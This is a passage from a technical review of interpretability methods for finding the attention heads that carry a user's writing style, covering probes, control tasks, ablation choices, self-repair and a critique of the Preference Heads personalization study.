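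The same copying could happen with style. Suppose a head in layer 10 detects the student's use of lower case in the posts and writes it into the residual stream. A head in layer 25 that tracks the day of the seminar reads the whole stream, and some of the lower-case signal passes through its value matrix. A probe on the later head would then identify the student, but removing that head would leave the style intact. As a first check, a researcher could probe the residual stream just before each layer. If the stream already separates the student from the professor, a high score for a head in that layer is weak evidence that the head contributes to style.

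Direct questioning also shows a gap between the information a model encodes and what it uses in its answers. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party, it was right for 64.4 per cent of tweets, whereas a simple threshold on a score with an AUC of 0.945 would get something like 85 per cent right. Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between how accurately probes detected truth and how often the model answered truthfully. That figure probably overstates the difference, because a probe choosing between two labels would be right half the time by guessing, while a model writing its own answer would not.

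Li and colleagues also found that the best direction for classifying a head's outputs was not the best for changing the model's behaviour. Shifting heads along the probe's weights scored 34.8 per cent, while shifting them along the difference between the average true and average false outputs scored 42.3 per cent. Probes are trained to separate the classes as cleanly as possible, but later layers may depend on something else.

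A probe can also pick up topic, which is irrelevant to style. Tam broke the layer-18 activations down into simpler features. Of the ten with the most weight in predicting party, five were recognisable political themes, such as voting rights or complaints about the tax authority and immigration. The probe was therefore using topic at least as much as style. A probe for the student could do equally well by detecting mentions of football and exams instead of style.

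Labels can also combine several properties. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that activations for right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about civil liberty in a layer of Llama-3-8B. They therefore replaced the single left–right axis with four axes. "The student's style" also combines several properties, and separate probes for capitals, punctuation and sentence length would show whether one head encodes all three.

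Another problem with pairs made by a language model is that the model has its own style. If GPT-4 writes the neutral versions of all thirty of the student's posts, every neutral text is also a GPT-4 text. A head that detects GPT-4's phrasing would then rank highest for the student, the professor and everyone else. The per-user steering vectors described earlier could have the same problem if a model writes the neutral texts, since they also contrast a user's texts with neutral ones.

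DRESS's mixed design avoids part of this problem. GPT-4 wrote the neutral member in 51 per cent of the Shakespeare pairs and the styled member in the rest, so a head that recognised only GPT-4's writing would be about 51 per cent accurate, or 63 per cent in the Chinese set. But the ordinary answers to the general questions also read like a chatbot's. If a language model wrote them, a head that only distinguished Shakespeare's own lines from machine-written text would be about 75 per cent accurate.

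### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed through its own learning capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. "Seminar" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. They defined

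selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, gives the same formula.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network could memorise most of the control task's labels, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes for heads.

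Controls can also change which layer ranks highest. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probes relied more on word identity. Similarly, ranking heads by accuracy alone could favour those that carry the user's vocabulary over those that carry style more generally.

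Style is a property of a whole text, so assigning random labels to single words doesn't suit it. One alternative is to shuffle the labels among the texts, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did ten times in a study of geographical knowledge. In a search over a thousand heads, this would show how accurate the best head's probe can be by chance. The student's thirty posts and their neutral versions make 60 texts, and a fifth of them is 12. A probe that guesses gets at least 10 of the 12 right about 1.9 per cent of the time, so about 20 of 1,024 heads would reach at least 83 per cent accuracy without encoding any information about style.

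Shuffling doesn't control for topic, but a method from another field can be adapted to do so. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average AUC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which shows that they used information beyond position.

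Controls for style can use subject instead of position. One control gives all texts about football the same random label and all texts about exams another. A head that separates these labels well carries information about the subject. The other control shuffles the labels "student" and "neutral" among the football texts. If a head separates the real labels much better than the shuffled ones, it carries information beyond the subject.

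A low selectivity score doesn't rule a head out. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe, because the model's activations may contain what the task requires. A head could encode both the topic of football and the student's punctuation, and the topic information could produce a high score on the subject control. High selectivity also doesn't show that the model uses the signal, since a copied signal can pass every control described here.

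### Attention to the profile is only a lead

Another way to find candidates is to measure how much of its attention each head puts on the student's old posts while the model writes the announcement. A high weight is not enough on its own, because if the posts take up 600 of the prompt's 650 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would put 92 per cent of its weight on them. Researchers would have to compare the weight with the profile's share of the prompt, and preferably with the same head's weight on a neutral profile of the same length.

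Attention weights also don't reflect the value vectors they multiply. A head could give the exclamation marks a weight of 0.7 but extract a value vector of length 0.1, for a contribution of 0.07. Another could give them a weight of 0.05 and extract a vector of length 10, for a contribution of 0.5. An attention map would highlight the first head, although the second contributes about seven times as much. Even a large contribution doesn't affect style if later layers don't use it.

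In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a model for tables of numbers and found two heads with equally focused attention but very different effects on its predictions. They scored each head's attention on a scale where values near 0 mean that it focuses on very few places. Two of the three heads in the first layer scored 0.22. Removing one of them affected the predictions more than removing any other head in that layer, while removing the other had almost no effect. TabPFN is much smaller than a language model and the data were artificial, so the result shows only that this mismatch can occur.

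A search based on attention maps could also miss a head that helps produce the style. An early head may copy information about the student's habits from the posts to the tokens of the request. A later head could then use that information with almost no attention to the profile.

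## Removing heads: ablation methods and compensation by later layers

Probes and attention maps can suggest which heads to test. Ablation is the simplest causal test. A researcher removes a head's contribution and checks whether the student's style weakens:

1. Put the student's posts and the request in the prompt, and record the log-probability that the model gives to the announcement the student really wrote.
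2. Run the model again on the same text, but replace the head's output with something that carries no information about the student. The later layers then work from the altered residual stream.
3. Subtract the second log-probability from the first. A positive difference means that the head was helping the model predict the student's text.
4. Repeat with other texts and users, and average the differences.

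The Preference Contribution Score in the Preference Heads study is an average of this kind.

An ablation has to replace a head's output before the output matrix mixes the heads together. Replacing it afterwards is a small programming error that can make the results meaningless. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, and the attention layer's final output has 768. Setting the first 64 of those 768 numbers to zero does not remove the first head, because after the mixing each number contains contributions from all 12 heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and compared it with the correct procedure on a task where the model repeats a four-word sequence. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two procedures had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the top five heads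 had no head in common.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of an ablation's effect when the model starts near 0 or 100 per cent. GPT-2 small completed 99.5 per cent of Huang's copying examples correctly and none of the arithmetic ones. Ablation can't lower the arithmetic score, and on the copying examples the model can lose a good deal of confidence before any answer changes. A judge that only decides whether the student wrote a text has the same weakness, so Huang's advice to use log-probabilities applies to style too.

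### What to put in the head's place

Suppose a head's output is a single number, 6 with the student's profile in the prompt and 4 with the professor's. The later layers subtract 5 and use the result as the model's preference for an informal opening, which is +1 for the student and −1 for the professor. The apparent damage from removing this head depends on the replacement:

| Method | Replacement for the student's 6 | Preference for informality | Change |
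|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | – | +1 | – |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5 | −6 |
| Mean ablation | 5, the average for the two users | 0 | −1 |
| Resample ablation | 4, the output for the professor | −1 | −2 |

*Zero ablation* sets the head's output to zero. In this example, that makes the model's preference against informality five times as strong as it is with the professor's profile. The later layers never received such a value in training, so the model may produce very stiff prose or nonsense. Either result would look like strong evidence that the head matters for style, even though the head shifted the preference by only one point for each user.

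*Mean ablation* replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts, so it measures how much the variation between prompts matters. It leaves in place whatever the head contributes for every user. If that shared contribution is what makes the model imitate the user's writing samples at all, instead of writing like a chatbot, mean ablation won't reveal it. Averaging over prompts without a profile would remove that contribution too, so researchers have to state which prompts they averaged over.

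Token positions also complicate the average. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compute a separate mean for each position in the prompt, which makes sense when every prompt follows a similar template. With user profiles, the fortieth token may be an exclamation mark for the student and part of a subordinate clause for the professor, so a mean for that position can combine unrelated tokens.

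*Resample ablation* replaces the head's output with one it produced on another prompt, so that this head alone responds to someone else's text. The replacement is realistic on its own, but it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream, which still reflects the student. It also adds new information, and half of the change in the table comes from adding the professor's formality rather than losing the student's informality. The result depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative prompts per test because single replacements gave noisy results. If the other prompt is chosen to differ only in the user, the method becomes activation patching.

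Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that these methods mix. *Deletion* is the loss of what the head conveyed about the prompt, and *spoofing* is the harm from false or contradictory information in the replacement. Their method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant replacement that changes the model's predictions least on average over a set of prompts. That constant contains no information about the individual prompt, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

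They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component (an attention head or an MLP layer), optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. At least on this task, most of the damage that researchers usually measure for a typical component may therefore be an artefact of the replacement.

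The ablation method also affected how components ranked. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence containing different names, which changes little except the relevant information. The correlation with this reference ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation can hide a head's effect when the set of prompts is too narrow. If a researcher tuned the constant only on prompts with the student's profile, the best value in the example above would be 6, and removing the head would appear to do no harm. The prompts therefore have to come from many users with different styles.

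Other comparisons suggest the choice between zero and mean ablation matters much less. Bair and colleagues removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for maths word problems. Performance fell by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples of the data. Li and Subramani removed larger groups of heads and MLP layers from five models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97.

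These results may be compatible with Li and Janson's. Both newer studies removed groups of components already selected as important and counted wrong answers, whereas Li and Janson measured each component separately, including many that hardly matter. Searching a thousand heads for small changes in the student's log-probability is closer to Li and Janson's setting. Zero ablation therefore seems a poor choice for ranking style heads, even if it is adequate for confirming that a selected group has a large effect.

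### Changing what a head moves or where it attends

Removing one head can change where later heads attend, because their queries and keys are computed from the altered residual stream. *Pattern-preserving ablation* prevents this. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, run the intact model and record every head's attention weights. They then run it again without the chosen head, forcing the other heads to use the recorded weights. Later heads therefore attend to the same tokens as before, although the values they move from those tokens can still change.

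Pattern-preserving ablation tests whether a head's content matters when attention stays fixed, so it can miss a head that works by directing later heads' attention. Suppose an early head tags the tokens of the request as belonging to a prompt with informal samples, and a later head uses that tag to find the student's exclamation marks. If the early head is ablated but the recorded attention weights are kept, the later head still attends to the exclamation marks, and the early head looks unimportant. Fixed weights also stop later heads from compensating by shifting their attention. Aoyama and Wilcox found that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results, but they studied how well small models predict human reading times, which may depend less on such chains of heads.

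Rivière and Trott (2025) made the opposite change in *Start Making Sense(s)*, which studied heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". They set a head's query and key weights to zero rather than removing its output. Apart from the effect of any bias terms, every available token then gets the same score, so the head still moves information but no longer selects where it comes from. For a head that puts 0.7 of its attention on the student's exclamation marks, this would test whether the selection matters. The head's output would become an average over the whole prompt, which could still carry some of the student's style.

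They also tried resetting these weights to their values after the first step of training. In the smaller of their two models, this did somewhat more damage than setting them to zero, so weights, like outputs, have no single neutral replacement.

### Profile tokens and response tokens

A head produces an output at every token position, so a researcher must also decide where to remove it. If the student's prompt has 600 tokens of old posts, followed by a request and then the announcement, there are at least three possible tests:

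- **At the profile tokens only.** This tests whether the head helps the model process the posts, for instance by recording that a sentence began without a capital. The head still works normally while the model writes.
- **At the response tokens only.** This tests whether the head contributes while the model writes, for instance by fetching information from the posts. Whatever it added to the posts' own representations remains available to other heads.
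- **At both.** This measures the head's overall contribution, but can't show at which stage the head mattered.

Suppose removing a head only at the profile tokens raises the loss on the student's text by 0.01 nats, removing it only at the response tokens raises the loss by 0.20, and removing it at both raises the loss by 0.21. The head's output probably matters mainly while the model is writing the response. If the loss instead rose by 0.20 for the profile tokens and 0.01 for the response tokens, the head would more likely be preparing information about the student that other heads later retrieve. The request tokens need a separate test, because a head may collect information about the student's habits there before the response begins.

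Even removing the head only at the response tokens doesn't isolate its use of the profile, because under teacher forcing the head can also attend to the student's words "ok so seminar's" earlier in the announcement. A narrower test would block only the head's attention to the posts.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) has a useful way to report such results. It removes heads at all positions but plots the rise in loss separately for early and late tokens, averaged over 10,000 web documents. For the student's announcement, a rise in loss only on the first few tokens would suggest that the head only sets the style at the start.

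### Total and direct effect

The procedure at the start of this section measures a head's *total effect*, the change in the model's output when the researcher replaces the head's output and lets later components respond. The *direct effect* is the change when every other component keeps its output from the intact run. Researchers usually measure both on a logit, the score the model gives a possible next token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

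The direct effect is easy to compute because the residual stream is a sum. In the notation used earlier for a head's output, and leaving out a learned rescaling, head i contributes

DEᵢ = (oᵢWᵢ · w) / σ

to the logit of a token. Here w is the model's output vector for that token, and σ is the factor by which the final normalisation step divides the residual stream. If the dot product with the vector for "ok" is 10 and σ is 20, the head adds 0.5 to the logit of "ok".

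McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the position where the model predicts the next token can directly affect that prediction. Anything a head does at the positions of the student's old posts can affect it only through at least one later attention head. They also measured a large total effect but almost no direct effect for typical early attention layers, whose output later layers process further. Ranking heads by direct effect would therefore favour late heads that make the student's words more likely, and would miss early heads that extract the student's habits from the posts.

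### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that removing a component often does less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would, even though the removal may also disrupt later components. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they removed whole attention layers one at a time by resample ablation and compared every later layer's direct effect on the leading answer with that in the intact run.

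In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. The researchers called this increase in a later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. For removals in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single heads and ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its training data, removed each head by resample ablation, and measured the logit of the correct next token. They did similar tests on other models and defined

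self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the total change in the logit, and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's own direct effect.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits, so removing it gives a ΔDE of about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model restored three-fifths of the loss. If the token is the student's "ok" and the other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.5 would cut the odds of "ok" by 39 per cent, but a fall of 0.2 cuts them by only 18 per cent.

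Self-repair can also be negative. If the logit fell by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2, meaning that removing the head had also disrupted later components that relied on it.

When many of the heads in the later layers were removed, the components after them compensated for the loss, though usually incompletely and very unevenly. For the same head, this self-repair could restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, which improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these were not clearly related to how much the logit changed when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the rest of the model may repair the loss of such a head almost completely.

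Normalisation causes some of this repair. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves all the other contributions slightly larger. Suppose the logit of "ok" is 10, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the remaining contributions grow by 2 per cent. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

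Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Zero ablation is especially prone to this compensation. In a test on one head, it shrank the residual stream on all the tokens where the head mattered most, while resample ablation did so on about 91 per cent of them. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

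Another mechanism involves neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "ok" and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, but the head's net contribution to the intact model was only 0.3. In this case, the total effect fairly measures that contribution and the direct effect overstates it. A gap between the two effects is therefore not enough to show that a backup head has taken over.

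### Self-repair in newer and larger models

These measurements come from models such as Chinchilla, GPT-2, Pythia and the original Llama-7B, and neither study examined style. At least the normalisation mechanism should carry over to newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These use RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation, and Rushing and Nanda note that it produces the same kind of repair.

Larger models may also have more heads with overlapping functions. When Rivière and Trott disabled the heads they had selected, performance fell about 30 times as much in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads. They suggest redundancy as one explanation, though a single head would matter less in the larger model even if each head did a different job. Bair and colleagues' result for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, shows that a few heads can still be critical in a larger model.

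Ablating heads can improve a model's score on some tasks. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) disabled about 5 to 10 heads in Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. The score on one set of competition maths problems rose from 30.0 to 36.6, but that set has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two more correct answers. The score on another set fell from 67.4 to 61.4. The paper suggests that some of the heads were overactive or redundant.

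A null result from removing one head doesn't show that the head contributes nothing to how the model represents the student's style. Later components may have restored what it contributed, another head may already supply the same information, or the researcher may have removed it at the wrong tokens. Comparing total and direct effects helps, because a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect near zero is adding something to the intact model's output. But if both are near zero, the head might still pass information to later heads that can also get it elsewhere.

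Self-repair undermines positive ablation results less than null ones. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. But a cutoff could easily misclassify heads with borderline effects.

### Removing more and more heads

Researchers can address self-repair by removing the possible backup heads as well. In cumulative ablation, they rank the heads, remove the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plot the remaining style score against the number removed. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) follows this procedure, removing 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 heads, and so on up to all the heads in the model. It compares each ranking with five random orders.

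The table shows invented curves for the student. The style score could be the increase in the log-probability the model assigns to the student's texts when the posts are in the prompt, scaled so that the intact model scores 100.

| Heads removed | A few heads carry the style | Many heads share it | A group of heads back each other up | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
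| 5 | 15 | 91 | 96 | 99 |
| 20 | 12 | 70 | 20 | 97 |
| 100 | 8 | 25 | 12 | 80 |

The sparse-heads hypothesis predicts the first curve and its rival predicts the second, although a gradual decline can also occur when only a few heads matter but they are ranked poorly. If the score stays steady and then drops sharply, the heads may have been compensating for one another until too few remained.

A sharp drop can also mean that the whole model has stopped working, so the researcher needs a second curve for something unrelated to style, such as whether the announcement still gives the right day. If both curves drop sharply at 20 heads, the researcher can learn little about the student's style from the drop.

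Comparisons become harder as more heads are removed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed 128, 256 or 512 heads from a reasoning model and compared them with equal numbers of other heads from the same layers. At 512, some layers had too few other heads left to match the number removed. If a researcher removes 60 per cent of the heads in a layer, at least a third of any comparison group of the same size must come from the removed heads.

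The ranking can miss redundant heads. In the toy model where either of two heads was enough to produce the style, removing one at a time had no effect, so both would rank near the bottom. A cumulative curve based on that ranking would stay flat until it reached them. Recalculating the ranking after each removal helps if a backup becomes important only once the main head is gone, though for the first ten heads of a 1,024-head model this takes 10,195 ablation runs per text instead of 1,024. Recalculating doesn't help when neither head has any effect alone. To be certain of finding such a pair, researchers would have to test all 523,776 pairs, so in practice they have to remove plausible groups together, such as all the heads that attend strongly to the student's punctuation.

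## The Preference Heads study: scoring heads by the loss their removal causes

In the Preference Heads study, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues removed heads one at a time and ranked them by how much worse the model became at predicting users' own texts. They take the results as support for the sparse-heads hypothesis, and they also use the top-ranked heads to personalize the model's output.

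### From head scores to steered text

For every head h, Zhang and colleagues calculate the teacher-forced loss L on the user's real text y*, given the request x and the profile u, once with the full model M and once with h masked. The Preference Contribution Score (PCS) is the average rise in loss:

PCS(h) = average of [L(M without h, x, u, y*) − L(M, x, u, y*)]

If the loss on the student's announcement is 2.00 with all heads and 2.06 with one head masked, the example contributes 0.06 to that head's score. The K heads with the highest scores are the Preference Heads. Results improved as K grew, then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues describe the best K only as a moderate number of heads.

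Different users may depend on different heads, but one user's texts may be too few for a reliable ranking. The study therefore also pools similar users:

1. A pretrained sentence encoder turns each user's past texts into a vector.
2. A standard clustering method, k-means, groups users whose vectors are close together.
3. The researchers recalculate PCS within each cluster, which gives every cluster its own Preference Heads.
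4. When a user makes a request, the system either uses the nearest cluster's heads (hard routing) or combines the heads of several clusters, weighted by similarity (soft routing).

Hard routing did slightly better on classification tasks and soft routing on text generation. Sentence encoders respond strongly to subject matter, so the student may well be grouped with football fans rather than with people who avoid capital letters. Zhang and colleagues say that the clusters reflect both style and areas of interest.

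Their steering method, Differential Preference Steering (DPS), runs the model twice for each new token, once intact and once with the Preference Heads masked. It then combines the two sets of logits:

logits = (1 + γ) × full model − γ × masked model

The number γ sets the strength. Suppose the model is about to write the first word of the student's announcement, and γ is 0.5:

| | "ok" | "hi" | Chance of "ok" between the two |
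|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.0 | 1.8 | 55% |
| Preference Heads masked | 1.2 | 1.9 | 33% |
| DPS | 2.4 | 1.75 | 66% |

The calculation gives 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.4 for "ok" and 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.75 for "hi". The heads already raised "ok" relative to "hi", and DPS adds another half of that effect.

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had already used this contrast to keep a model faithful to the documents in its prompt. It masks retrieval heads, which copy passages from the prompt. Its formula uses log-probabilities instead of logits, but gives the same next-token probabilities when the contrast strength is the same. DPS therefore differs from DeCoRe mainly in which heads it masks, although one version of DeCoRe also varies the strength from token to token.

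Gema and colleagues mask a head by multiplying its output by zero. If Zhang and colleagues do the same, PCS has the weaknesses of zero ablation described earlier.

The positions at which they mask the heads also matter. Zhang and colleagues estimate that DPS adds 6 per cent to the computation for a 512-token prompt and 2 per cent for a 2,048-token prompt, if the model writes 32 tokens. The increase is this small because both runs share the processed prompt, which is possible only if the heads are left unmasked on the prompt and the masking starts with the response. If PCS masks heads at every position, it could select a head that acts only on the student's old posts. DPS could not amplify that head's effect, because the effect would be present in both runs.

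### Results on LaMP

Zhang and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B on tasks from LaMP, the benchmark described earlier. All three models did the three text-generation tasks, and the first two also did citation identification, movie tagging and product rating. DPS had three rivals, each of which also contrasts two sets of predictions:

- **Context Aware Decoding (CAD)** contrasts predictions made with the full context and with a weakened one.
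- **DoLa** contrasts the predictions of later and earlier layers.
- **DeCoRe** is the retrieval-head method described above.

The table gives the main measure for each task. Higher is better except for product rating, where the measure is the average error in stars.

| Task | Model | CAD | DeCoRe | DoLa | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | Llama-3-8B | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.169 | 0.179 |
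| | Qwen2-7B | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| Scholarly titles (ROUGE-1) | Llama-3-8B | 0.353 | 0.401 | 0.364 | 0.324 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 0.420 | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.407 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.438 | 0.414 | 0.436 | 0.398 |
| Tweet paraphrasing (ROUGE-1) | Llama-3-8B | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.337 | 0.339 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 0.359 | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.353 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.334 | 0.341 | 0.329 | 0.344 |
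| Citation identification (accuracy) | Llama-3-8B | 0.624 | 0.623 | 0.616 | 0.636 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 0.623 | 0.540 | 0.679 | 0.693 |
| Movie tagging (accuracy) | Llama-3-8B | 0.455 | 0.464 | 0.280 | 0.461 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 0.185 | 0.232 | 0.241 | 0.390 |
| Product rating (error) | Llama-3-8B | 0.443 | 0.444 | 0.420 | 0.424 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.320 | 0.328 |

DPS is the best method in 7 of the 15 rows. Its largest gain is on movie tagging with Qwen2-7B, where it reaches 0.39 and the next-best method reaches 0.24. Its clearest failure is on scholarly titles, where it has the lowest ROUGE-1 in all three models, and the lowest ROUGE-L and METEOR. A good title has to take its words from the new abstract, and stronger steering towards the user's past titles may make that harder.

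In Zhang and colleagues' table, DoLa has a lower error than DPS on product rating with Llama-3-8B, and all three rival methods have lower errors than DPS with Qwen2-7B. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that DPS has the lowest error on this task. The results for titles are also hard to reconcile with their description of the gains as consistent across models and task formats.

DPS does best on movie tagging and citation identification, which leave no room for style, so any gain there must come from topical preferences or something more general. In tweet paraphrasing, where style matters most, DPS leads by 0.002 in Llama-3-8B and 0.003 in Mistral-7B and trails CAD by 0.006 in Qwen2-7B. Random variation alone could produce differences of this size. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that ROUGE-1 for Llama-3-8B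 on the same task varied with a standard deviation of about 0.002 when only the random seed changed.

### No comparison with ordinary decoding

None of the rows shows how the models perform with the profile in the prompt but without contrast. The preprint that Zhang and colleagues released in April has the same result tables. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether DPS improved the models' personalisation or only harmed it less than the rival methods did.

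Gema and colleagues do include results for Llama-3-8B without DeCoRe. The version of DeCoRe that varies its strength raised accuracy from 60.6 to 66.1 per cent on questions where the model must answer from an altered document rather than from its own memory. It also lowered the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed from 70.2 to 68.4 per cent, a loss that would not appear in a table containing only rival decoding methods.

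The PURPLE study and *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (2025), whose own method is CFRAG, also ran Llama-3-8B on the same six tasks, with ordinary decoding. Both include runs in which a standard search tool selects five of the user's records and the model simply responds. The ranges below come from runs with two search tools in each study.

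| Task | DPS | Ordinary decoding in the PURPLE study | Ordinary decoding in the CFRAG study |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.179 | 0.167–0.172 | 0.180–0.181 |
| Scholarly titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.324 | 0.410–0.411 | 0.464 |
| Tweet paraphrasing (ROUGE-1) | 0.339 | 0.314–0.321 | 0.339–0.345 |
| Citation identification (accuracy) | 0.636 | 0.569–0.585 | 0.624–0.633 |
| Movie tagging (accuracy) | 0.461 | 0.452–0.472 | 0.426–0.457 |
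| Product rating (error) | 0.424 | 0.314–0.328 | 0.353–0.406 |

DPS is close to or slightly above ordinary decoding on four tasks, but clearly worse than ordinary decoding in either study on scholarly titles and product rating. The prompts and selected records differ, so this comparison is only a rough substitute for the missing row.

The movie-tagging results for Qwen2-7B show how rough a comparison across studies is. In the CFRAG study, ordinary decoding scored 0.291 without a profile and 0.353 to 0.367 with one. All three of DPS's rivals scored below 0.25, so most of DPS's apparent lead could come from those methods making the model worse. But *ClusterRAG* (2026) reports 0.521 for the same model without a profile. Because the no-profile scores differ so much between the two studies, only a baseline from Zhang and colleagues' own set-up can show how much DPS helped.

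### Why a high score need not involve the user

PCS measures a causal effect because the researcher masks a head and measures the change in loss. However, both losses in the formula come from runs with the right user's profile in the prompt, so PCS can't show whether the head's effect depends on that profile. Masking a head that helps the model write grammatical English raises the loss on the student's text, just as masking a head that carries the student's habits would.

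A researcher can correct for this by measuring the same ablation with another user's profile, u′, in the prompt and subtracting its effect. The text y* remains the student's:

double difference(h) = [L(M without h, x, u, y*) − L(M, x, u, y*)] − [L(M without h, x, u′, y*) − L(M, x, u′, y*)]

The invented losses below are all for the student's announcement, with either the student's or the professor's profile in the prompt.

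| | Student's profile | Professor's profile | Benefit of the right profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 2.00 | 2.60 | 0.60 |
| Head A masked | 2.15 | 2.74 | 0.59 |
| Head B masked | 2.06 | 2.59 | 0.53 |

Masking head A raises the loss by 0.15 with the right profile and by 0.14 with the wrong one, so its double difference is 0.01. Masking head B changes the loss by 0.06 and −0.01, respectively, so its double difference is 0.07. PCS ranks head A well above head B, but the double difference ranks head B higher.

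The last column shows why the double difference is more relevant. The student's profile lowers the loss by 0.60 compared with the professor's. Removing head A leaves nearly all of that benefit, so the model must need head A for any user. Removing head B reduces the benefit by 0.07, or about an eighth.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their Preference Heads resemble head A. Bair and colleagues found universal heads whose removal harms many abilities, which suggests that heads like A exist in models of this size. Scores averaged over many users would be especially likely to favour these heads, because the need for grammatical English remains in the average while habits peculiar to one user tend to cancel out.

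### Choosing the other user's profile

The double difference does not separate style from subject, because the professor and the student differ in both. If the student's real text is about football, a head that carries football words from the old posts will help with the student's profile but not with the professor's. Its double difference will be large even if it carries no style.

The wrong profile can also raise the loss. In the example, masking head B slightly lowered the loss under the professor's profile, presumably because B had been passing on the professor's formality. The double difference adds this 0.01 to B's score. Adding it is reasonable for a head that passes on the style of whichever user is in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the head is specific to the student.

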